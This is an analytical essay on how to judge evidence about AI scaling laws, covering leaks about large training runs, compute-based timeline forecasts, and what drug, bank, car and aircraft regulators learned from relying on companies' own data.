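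A concession from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more informative. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted that December, Clark wrote that the reports were true in a very narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought them false in a larger sense, because developers could now also scale the compute a model uses when answering. Anthropic depends on faith in scaling, so Clark's admission about benchmarks deserves more weight than his claim that the reports were false overall.

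Some outside analysts rejected the reports altogether. In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) put the "failures" of Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus in quotation marks and complained that commentators were seizing on any pessimistic story.

### What GPT-4.5 settled

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called the model its "largest and best model for chat yet" and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. Chen told Kantrowitz that it was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". But Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) noted that OpenAI's white paper did not class it as a frontier model, even though it was trained with more compute and data than any earlier OpenAI release.

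Reviewers were less impressed than Chen. The Decoder found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much smaller model, did better than GPT-4.5 in many areas. Transformer reported that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing, and quoted Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than an earlier Claude model.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with Claude doesn't test OpenAI's scaling law, because Anthropic used different data and methods. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected from tmychow's pretraining trend, so it could have disappointed commercially and still improved about as much as expected from its extra compute.

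OpenAI could help outsiders check rumours about GPT-4.5's returns to scale by publishing the model's predicted and actual loss on the company's internal codebase. According to *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood's notes on an OpenAI talk about the training run, staff still regarded loss on that codebase as their best test on unseen text. OpenAI used the same test for its GPT-4 prediction, but it has published neither figure for GPT-4.5.

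### The Mythos rumour and disclosure

In March 2026, a rumour spread online that a laboratory's largest training run had beaten scaling-law predictions. Later that month, a mistake at Anthropic revealed a new model, and it was easy to take this as confirmation of the rumour.

The documented part comes from a Fortune report of 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a store that anyone could search, including a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. Fortune and two outside security researchers reviewed the draft. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, that it was larger than the company's Opus models, and that it scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic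 confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a model it considered a step change, and blamed human error for the exposure.

Nolan's report gives no loss or compute figures and doesn't mention a scaling law. Texts that appeared online the next day matched the report, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They were two versions of one post, differing only in whether the model was called Mythos or Capybara. They also described the model as very expensive to serve. This suggests that the model is large but doesn't show how well it used its training compute.

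After Claude Mythos was officially announced, Beren (2026) guessed in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that it had 10 to 20 trillion parameters. He saw it as an ordinary next step in pretraining, with the scaling laws still holding, and attributed its strong software results partly to later training. On that reading, the model did not exceed expectations.

### How the claims turned out

| Claim | What came later | Result |
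|---|---|---|
| Orion gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3 | A disappointed reception for GPT-4.5 | Probably right, but a tenfold step would do this anyway |
| Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding | Weak results against Claude, which is a different comparison | Unclear |
| OpenAI would not release Orion before early 2025 (one Bloomberg source) | Release on 27 February 2025 | Right |
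| AI progress as a whole was slowing (many readers' conclusion) | Faster growth on Epoch AI's capability index | Wrong |
| Mythos was far more capable than Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's draft) | Anthropic's system card and METR's tests | Largely right |
| A laboratory's largest run beat scaling-law expectations | No published forecast or loss | Unresolved |

The fourth row is an example of a true report leading to a false conclusion. The November sources were complaining about larger pretraining runs, and readers who applied those complaints to AI as a whole missed the change in training methods that was already under way. On Epoch AI's index, the best scores have risen much faster with reasoning training than without it.

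OpenAI's later choices don't settle the question about pretraining either. Epoch AI's view that OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, fits the leaks. But OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You told Transformer that it had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. A company with that shortage might postpone a larger run even if its scaling law was working well.

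Anthropic's own index shows faster improvement for Mythos, but the index measures abilities rather than loss. To know whether the training run reached a lower loss than a scaling law predicted, outsiders would need the forecast, the date Anthropic made it, the compute and the final loss.

### What leaks add and where they mislead

Leaks can reveal results that a company has chosen not to publish. Nothing Google or Anthropic had officially said by November 2024 would have given readers reason to suspect a disappointing run. Bloomberg's sources also attributed Orion's weakness at coding to a lack of suitable training data, three months before anyone outside OpenAI could try the model.

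The Mythos disclosure bypassed much less of the company's vetting. Anthropic lost control of the timing, but it had written the draft for publication, so it had already chosen which claims to make. A leaked marketing text is about as informative as a published one. An employee's complaint to a reporter, or an internal log, is a different kind of evidence because the company didn't prepare it for publication.

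Leaks are also fragmentary, since a source may have used a model for a week without seeing the scaling ladder behind it. They can be out of date. Bloomberg's account of Orion's coding problems described the model as it was in late summer, and OpenAI had since put it through months of post-training. Sources have motives too, such as a grievance or a preference for another line of research, and readers can't assess these when the source is anonymous.

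Reporters also select which leaks to publish. A training run that ends at its predicted loss is not news, so the runs that reach the press will tend to be those that did surprisingly well or badly. Someone who followed scaling only through leaks would repeatedly read that it had stalled or broken through, even if most runs performed as predicted.

### A procedure for weighing a leak

1. **Find the original report.** Details change in retelling. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* has Orion matching GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, where Dataconomy has a fifth. Dataconomy also added its own conclusion that the remaining training was unlikely to bring much.
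2. **Count independent sources, not outlets.** TechCentral and NDTV carried the same Bloomberg text. The Reuters story ran on 11 November as *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) and again days later with "rivals" in the headline. A later article by the reporters who broke the Orion story, *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, may draw on some of the same people.
3. **Identify what was measured, and against what.** It could be loss, benchmark scores or commercial value. Only a loss set against an earlier prediction tests a scaling law directly.
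4. **Ask who gains.** Sutskever was building an alternative to larger pretraining runs. Gary Marcus, who wrote *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, had argued since 2022 that deep learning was hitting one. The Decoder expected Anthropic and OpenAI to time their strongest releases to suit their planned stock-market listings. Give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, like Clark's concession, or the complaint about "vague AI hype" by OpenAI's Noam Brown that Fortune (2025) quoted.
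5. **Assign a likelihood ratio.** For a rumour with no traceable source, it should be close to 1.
6. **Record a date for review.** Write down the claim, the ratio and the result that would count for or against it, before the model comes out.

### Three articles with one source

In November 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, eWeek's *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* and an article in Digital Trends all repeated the same story from The Information. Suppose a forecaster starts from even odds that Orion fell short of OpenAI's expectations, then reads all three articles to judge whether it did. The probabilities here are invented.

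The Information might publish such a report with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The report would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a forecaster's belief in the claim from 50 to 75 per cent. The three articles summarising the report add no evidence, because their writers would have summarised it whether or not the claim was true. A forecaster who treated each article as independent evidence with a ratio of 3 would get a combined ratio of 27 and a belief of 96 per cent.

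Bloomberg did its own reporting, but its two Orion sources may have been among the people who spoke to The Information. Suppose the chance that they were is one half. If so, Bloomberg's report would be equally probable whether the claim was true or false, say 0.4. If they were different people, the probability would again be 0.6 if the claim was true and 0.2 if it was false. Averaging the two cases gives 0.5 and 0.3, a ratio of 1.67. The two reports together have a ratio of 5, and the belief rises to 83 per cent.

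The likelihood ratio is much smaller for the claim that OpenAI's scaling law for loss had failed. A tenfold increase in compute might well have disappointed employees even if the law held, so the probability of The Information's report might be 0.5 if the law had failed and 0.4 if it had not. That would raise a 50 per cent probability of failure to only about 56 per cent.

One of Bloomberg's sources expected a release early in 2025, so 31 March 2025 would have been a sensible review date. By then GPT-4.5 had been out for a month, and its reception supported the first claim. The second claim would have needed a new review date, because OpenAI had released the model without publishing its loss.

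## Carrying the uncertainty into an AI timeline forecast

Compute-based timeline forecasts estimate how much training compute AI will need to reach some level of ability, then how soon developers will have that much. Forecasters use scaling laws for the first estimate, and the effect of an error in a law depends on how they use it. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues' correction to the Chinchilla formula could delay a forecast by about four years or bring it forward by about three, depending on whether the forecaster's target is a total loss or a reducible loss.

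### How three models use scaling laws

Most compute-based models forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the human brain. She estimated that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 operations for each second of thinking at human speed, and would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Her formula for the compute needed to train it is

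training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α,

where F is the number of operations per second and P the number of parameters. H is the horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before its trainers can tell how well it did. K·P^α is the number of training examples, so this α sets how fast the need for data grows with model size and is not the α in Chinchilla's formula.

Suppose a forecaster knows how much data a model with 10^11 parameters needs and extrapolates to one with 3 × 10^14 parameters. OpenAI's 2020 advice implies an α of 0.37, while DeepMind's implies 1, which makes the data requirement 155 times higher than OpenAI's does. Cotra used probability distributions for α and K, so she did not depend on either estimate of α. She considered the horizon, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. With typical horizons of half a minute, nine hours and a year, her median compute requirements were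 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used the loss itself in *Direct Approach* (2023). They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must be able to do the work behind them. Under their assumptions, the reducible loss, R, measures how far the model's text differs statistically from human text. An ideal judge who starts from even odds and stops at 90 per cent confidence must read about 1.76/R tokens on average. Halving R therefore doubles the time the judge needs, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also notes. Human judges need more text than an ideal one, by a factor that anyone using the method has to guess.

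The result is an upper bound, because a model could do good research without writing exactly like a person. Barnett wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he thought existing forecasting models were probably worse.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. The training requirement is a single input, so scaling exponents affect the date only through that number. In a comment on Barnett's post, a reader entered requirements of 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP and got dates between 2029 and 2044. When the reader doubled the assumed returns to software research, the range shrank to 2027–2033. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, errors in the training requirement change the date less, but the date depends more on how strong that feedback is assumed to be.

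### One correction with opposite effects

If a developer always divides its compute optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss falls as C^-γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β), where α and β are now Chinchilla's exponents. DeepMind's unrounded values give a γ of 0.155, and the re-fit gives 0.178. The table shows what each set of values implies, with time differences that assume compute grows fivefold each year. All the figures are illustrative.

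| Target | Original values | Re-fit | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the reducible loss | 88 times the compute | 49 times the compute | 4 months earlier |
| Total loss of 1.85 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 4 years later |
| Total loss of 1.80 | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | Impossible | Never |
| Reducible loss of 0.0044 | 6 × 10^34 FLOP | 3 × 10^32 FLOP | 3.3 years earlier |

The last target corresponds to the middle values of Epoch AI's assumptions for the Direct Approach: a text of about 21,000 tokens and a human judge 53 times slower than an ideal one. A forecaster should use the re-fit, but the comparison shows how much an error can matter if it goes unnoticed for two years.

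The irreducible loss, E, causes the reversal. It is 1.69 in the original and 1.82 in the re-fit. The re-fit's reducible loss is smaller and falls faster, which offsets the higher E at 10^21 FLOP, where the two formulas predict almost the same total loss, 2.30 and 2.31. But a loss of 1.85 is 0.157 above the original E and only 0.033 above the re-fitted one, and under the re-fit each halving of the remaining gap to E multiplies the required compute by 49.

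The re-fitted E has a standard error of 0.03. If E were 0.03 lower and nothing else changed, reaching a loss of 1.85 would take about 10^26 FLOP and happen 2.3 years earlier. If E were 0.03 higher, it would take about 4 × 10^33 FLOP and happen 8.6 years later, and if E were 0.033 higher, no amount of compute would be enough. This range overstates the uncertainty, because changing E alone shifts every predicted loss by the same amount, and the formula would no longer fit the runs. But E also depends on which runs the fit includes. Putting the five odd runs back in raises it to 1.89, and no amount of compute could then bring the loss down to 1.85.

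Leaving E out changes the forecast even more. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* adapted the OpenAI and DeepMind laws to plot them on one chart. Its formulas give losses of 2.35 (OpenAI) and 2.34 (DeepMind) at 10^21 FLOP, but 1.18 and 1.77 at 10^27, because the OpenAI law omits E and so has no lower limit.

### Why a loss is a poor stand-in for ability

A model's total loss depends partly on the text it is measured on. Predictable text has a low E, so a developer could reach 1.85 on computer code long before reaching it on web pages, without having a more capable model. A reader of Barnett's post raised the related concern that developers may already have trained their models on most scientific papers, and that further text that has little to do with science could keep lowering the average loss without improving the model's ability to do research.

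*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed distribution of pretraining data, although scaling in a broader sense has worked much more widely. Using the reducible loss removes part of the problem, but it has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on the fit. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.227 with DeepMind's values and 0.157 with the re-fit.

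Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. Krajewski and colleagues found that this extrapolated better than going through the loss. Forecasters still have to decide which score corresponds to the ability they care about.

### How much the assumed ability matters

*Now this is forecasting*, a 2024 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, compared the Direct Approach's forecasts under the original and re-fitted parameters, using a copy of Epoch AI's code. The re-fit moved the median date for transformative AI from 2054 to 2044, lowered the median compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2030 from 10 to 19 per cent. Putting the five anomalous runs back in made the dates earlier still, although a fit that includes them cannot reach a total loss of 1.85.

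The team warned that the code did not fully match Epoch AI's online model, so these dates are not an updated forecast. In the online model, whose median was 2033, the team changed the assumptions about ability instead:

| Assumption changed | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Judges between 5 and 100 times slower than an ideal judge, instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2039 |
| Judges between 2 and 5 times slower | 2076 |
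| Text ten times as long | 2057 |

These assumptions matter so much because the scaling law's exponent, γ, is small, so modest uncertainty about ability becomes enormous uncertainty about compute. A text ten times as long requires a reducible loss ten times smaller, which takes about 400,000 times the compute with the re-fitted γ and 2.9 million times with the original.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the length of text an 80 per cent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on an internal poll. If this interval is combined with the model's range for human judges, and the two Chinchilla parameter sets are treated as equally likely, the length of text accounts for roughly 54 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of required compute, the judges for 43 per cent and the choice of parameter set for 3 per cent. These shares are illustrative, but the two inputs based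 on opinion clearly contribute more uncertainty than the one based on training runs.

Epoch AI also made an adjustment that was not based on measured data. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI reduced each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP to five sevenths of its original value on a logarithmic scale. This lowers a requirement of 10^34 FLOP to about 10^31.4, which would be reached 3.7 years sooner if compute grows fivefold a year. That shift is slightly larger than the one from the correction to Chinchilla, and a forecaster who focuses only on the scaling exponent could overlook it.

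### Which input did most damage to biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s. Davidson's 2023 version moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2053 to 2043, where AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reviewed why both forecasts now look too late. He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecasts' assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements.

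The models projected that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson estimated at about 30 per cent a year and Epoch AI at 200 per cent. The table corrects one input at a time, using Alexander's figure of about twelve orders of magnitude for the distance to AGI.

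| Growth assumptions | Effective compute per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her forecast. Her main source covered six image-recognition models, whose compute requirements had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on improving image recognition, but not on a kind of model nobody had trained yet. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

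The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the falling price of compute, which made the forecast overconfident. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as today's median forecasts.

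Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch AI's figures. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but the match is weak confirmation because many current forecasters use the same growth figures. Nobody has tested the model's compute requirement for AGI, although researchers have measured the growth rates. Estimates of algorithmic progress could also be wrong because most compare models released in different years. They are too low if developers tend to use their best algorithms in their largest runs, and too high if they tend to use them in smaller ones.

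Future compute growth is also uncertain. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than that only while developers devote a larger share of their chips to each run or train for longer. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the four-year gap between the two estimates for a loss of 1.85 would become seven years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, the gap would shrink to 2.4 years.

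### Forecasts that extrapolate measured abilities

Other forecasters avoid the compute requirement by extrapolating what models can already do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to Alexander, its researchers guessed that AI would need to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself.

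METR estimated a task length of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 16 hours to 120, or three weeks of work, would take 2.9 doublings, and reaching 500 hours, or about three months of work, would take five. At an assumed rate of one doubling every five months, that would take 15 to 25 months. Using the ends of METR's confidence interval, 8.5 and 55 hours, widens the range to between 6 and 29 months. This calculation uses no scaling exponent, and its main inputs are public.

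Such forecasts still depend on evidence that developers hold. A trend continues only if its causes continue, and developers know the most about their planned training runs and the returns they are getting from reinforcement learning. A gain of 28 points on Epoch AI's capability index takes two years at the rate seen with reasoning models and nearly five at the rate without them. Someone extrapolating the slower trend in the summer of 2024 had no public data showing that it was about to change.

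Developers also decide when testers see a model, and they know how much compute it used to answer and whether test questions leaked into its training data. Before relying on a trend in task lengths or index scores, a forecaster should ask for the date each model finished training, the compute it used per task and any results from unreleased models.

### A procedure for the forecast

1. Define the ability by a test that people could carry out, and write down how loss or compute is supposed to predict the result. Do not use a total loss as the target.
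2. Sample whole parameter sets. Besiroglu and colleagues' bootstrap produced 4,000 sets of five values, and each set should stay together. Epoch AI's model instead gave α and β separate normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With DeepMind's B, moving β alone by that much changes the data term at 100 billion tokens from 0.34 to either 0.10 or 1.21, and the training runs rule out both.
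3. Vary the formula. Include laws with and without an irreducible loss, and fits that match the runs about equally well. Report the results for each formula before combining them.
4. Use distributions for algorithmic progress, compute growth and the required ability, and let growth rates change over time. Spend research time on an input according to its effect on the date.
5. Run the forecast again with each input fixed at its median, and report how much the range of dates narrows. The input that narrows it most is driving the spread.
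6. Say in advance which evidence would move the date, and by how much.

The table gives examples for the last step, using the re-fitted Chinchilla values and fivefold compute growth unless stated otherwise.

| New evidence | Illustrative effect |
|---|---|
| Experiments show that human judges are 10 times slower than an ideal judge, not 53 | The Direct Approach requirement rises about 12,000-fold, a delay of 5.8 years |
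| Growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year | Each further factor of 1,000 takes 7.5 years instead of 4.3 |
| Developers' records show that algorithms improve threefold a year, not 1.3-fold | Each further factor of 1,000 in effective compute takes 2.6 years instead of 3.7 |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP ends with a loss 1 per cent above its registered forecast | Making up the difference takes about 4.4 times the compute, or 11 months |

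At 10^23 FLOP, the same 1 per cent miss would amount to only four months, because the loss is further from E. DeepMind could publish the number for Chinchilla's final loss on the text it used for the fit, which would test the re-fit well beyond the runs it was based on. The original formula gives a loss of 1.92 and the re-fit gives 1.97, a gap about five times the error from reading losses off the chart.

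## What regulators of drugs, banks, cars and aircraft learned from relying on company data

Regulators of medicines, banks, cars and aircraft have relied for decades on companies' own tests and calculations. This reliance has led to failures in all four industries, but the regulators did not all lack the same information. US drug regulators had the complete test results, while doctors read a selection that made the drugs look better. Bank supervisors received forecasts whose accuracy they could check only afterwards. Car regulators saw the results of a test that Volkswagen's engineers had programmed their cars to pass. Aviation regulators had handed much of the checking to Boeing's own staff.

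### Antidepressant trials

A drug company must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support a new drug, and fix the methods of measurement and analysis beforehand. It later submits the results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the corresponding publications in medical journals.

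| FDA's verdict | Trials | In journals as positive | In journals as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials appeared positive (94 per cent), whereas the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51 per cent). The drugs' average effect was also 32 per cent larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

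These counts measure probabilities that AI forecasters have to guess. Of the unfavourable trials, 61 per cent went unpublished, compared with 3 per cent of the favourable ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.04 for favourable against unfavourable results, so a doctor who knew that a trial had gone unpublished could be almost sure that its result was unfavourable. But doctors first had to know that the trial existed. Turner's team obtained paper copies of the FDA's reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

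The rules had begun to change before the study appeared. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced they would accept only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required public registration of many trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, then examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47 per cent of the negative trials, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. The new rules probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity may also have contributed. Enforcement was weak, and the US government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

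A company that registers a trial can still change what the trial measures. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Published articles made ten negative trials look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or promoting a secondary outcome to the main one. Readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's reviews.

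### Banks that forecast their own risk

Banking is the closest parallel to scaling evidence, because the supervisor relies on a forecast that the regulated company has fitted. Banks must fund part of their business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. Since the late 1990s, supervisors have let large banks use their own models to calculate part of the capital they need. For trading, the model estimates the value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100.

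The bank holds the model, the positions and the data. Supervisors can examine them, but they also score the bank's loss forecasts, known as value at risk. The rules for scoring come from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), published by the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards. A bank counts its exceptions, the days in the last 250 on which it lost more than the forecast. Its capital requirement is the ten-day value at risk times a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions. The last two columns of the table give the probability of landing in each zone for an accurate model, whose forecast covers the loss on 99 per cent of days, and for a poor one, whose forecast covers it on 97 per cent.

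| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off worked. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about 11 per cent of accurate models and still accept 44 per cent of models that cover only 98 per cent of days. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound. The committee also urged banks to repeat the test with the results they would have had if they had held the same positions overnight, because fee income can hide a poor model.

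A bank can still gain by understating its risk. Suppose trading results follow a normal distribution and a bank reports its 97th percentile loss as its 99th. Its stated risk falls by 19 per cent. With the probabilities in the table, its multiplier averages 3.63, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank, so its capital requirement ends up about 4 per cent lower. The bank also benefits from the lower stated risk immediately, while the multiplier rises only later. This calculation leaves out any further action by the supervisor.

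Banks appear to have responded to this incentive. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied large banks in the US, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after allowing for differences between banks and for conditions that affected them all.

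Poor models could also produce some of this pattern, so Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks just above it had already incurred many of the costs of closer supervision, so they had less to lose from understating risk. They had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This supports the claim that banks deliberately under-reported risk, although a bank with five exceptions is also somewhat more likely to have a bad model than a bank with four.

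Evidence from loans is more direct. German banks moved their loans to model-based rules in stages, so two banks could estimate the same company's probability of default in the same year when only one estimate affected a capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower. The banks charged similar or higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew the risk. Estimates for existing borrowers did not drop when the rules changed, so the gap probably did not come from banks simply marking them down. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is a target.

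Changing the method of calculation can also change the result. A trading loss that would reach about $6.2 billion was emerging at JPMorgan in 2012 when the bank recalculated its value at risk with the previous year's method. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the result was $129 million, almost twice the figure the bank had first published.

Supervisors responded to the crisis by limiting the use and effect of banks' own models. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) withdrew internal models for some risks and restricted them for loans to banks and large companies, which default too rarely to be modelled reliably. It also introduced an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the total from a standard formula. If the formula gives 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank has to use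 72.5.

Regulators still disagree about how far to trust banks' internal models. In March 2026 US agencies proposed a framework that would end the largest banks' use of these models for credit and operational risk, but the agencies rejected the output floor for market risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. The international guidelines in BIS's *Credit risk* (2026) still allow approved banks to use their own estimates.

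### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car makers used to prove that a model met emission limits mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen had the engine software and could measure its cars' emissions on the road, while regulators saw mostly the laboratory results. The software detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during a test.

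Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment, and published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed tests in the state's own laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone did not explain the excess.

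Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. Regulators tested the cars again and refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. It had installed that software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties. US regulators added tests that manufacturers could not predict. The EU, which had already been preparing road tests, made them compulsory for new types of car from 2017.

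### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can delegate safety checks to engineers employed by the manufacturer. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing held the design history, safety analyses and simulator results for MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The FAA depended largely on what Boeing submitted.

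During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers later told government auditors that they had not. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault, while official guidance assumed pilots would respond within about four. A congressional committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA.

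The fault became public through two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A law passed in December 2020 required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say in who does the work it delegates to them, and introduced fines for managers who interfere with that work. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the engineers who responded had already perceived potential undue pressure.

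### Why regulators still rely on companies

A company usually knows its product better than anyone else, and it already has the data and the specialists. The Basel Committee argued in 2017 that a bank's own models should measure risk more accurately than a standard formula. Before model-based regulation, the rules set one capital requirement for each broad category of loan, so a bank needed as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one in the same category.

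Replacing the company's work would also be expensive. The acting head of the FAA told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all certification work itself. The FAA took back some tasks from Boeing after the crashes, but in 2025 it again let the company issue airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft.

An AI regulator would face the same shortage of staff and expertise. A company's own expertise also makes it harder to supervise. According to Behn and colleagues, many banks have more than 100 risk models, with thousands of parameters in total. They cite an argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that a crude rule can work better than a refined one when the regulator can't enforce the refined one. A threshold on training compute is a crude rule. A rule based on a developer's own forecast of what its model will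 be able to do would be more precise, but it would give the developer the same reason to skew its forecast that banks had to skew their risk estimates.

### Applying the safeguards to scaling evidence

A regulator could refuse to consider any scaling forecast unless the developer had registered it before the test, along with the planned runs, the text for measuring loss and the method of analysis. This would take little effort and would make missing results visible, but the developer could still try many small ladders in private and register the one that gave the best results. The regulator would also need a way to pressure developers to comply. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, whereas developers in the US and the EU can usually release a model without prior approval. The 737 MAX case suggests that a developer that changes its training recipe after registering should also report the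 change and file a new forecast beside the old one.

**Access to raw data.** FDA statisticians repeat a company's analysis from the patients' data. Scaling data would be much easier to handle. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated DeepMind's fit using 240 runs, with a few numbers for each. The obstacle is that these numbers reveal the sizes of a developer's models and datasets.

**Independent measurement.** The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagen's cars on the road without the company's software or permission. Outsiders can likewise test a released model on problems its developer has never seen, which is closer to a road test than a published benchmark is. But they can't measure a closed model's loss unless the developer reveals the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and they can't rerun the small models behind a scaling law. Independent tests can therefore expose a false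 claim about a model's ability more easily than a false claim about scaling.

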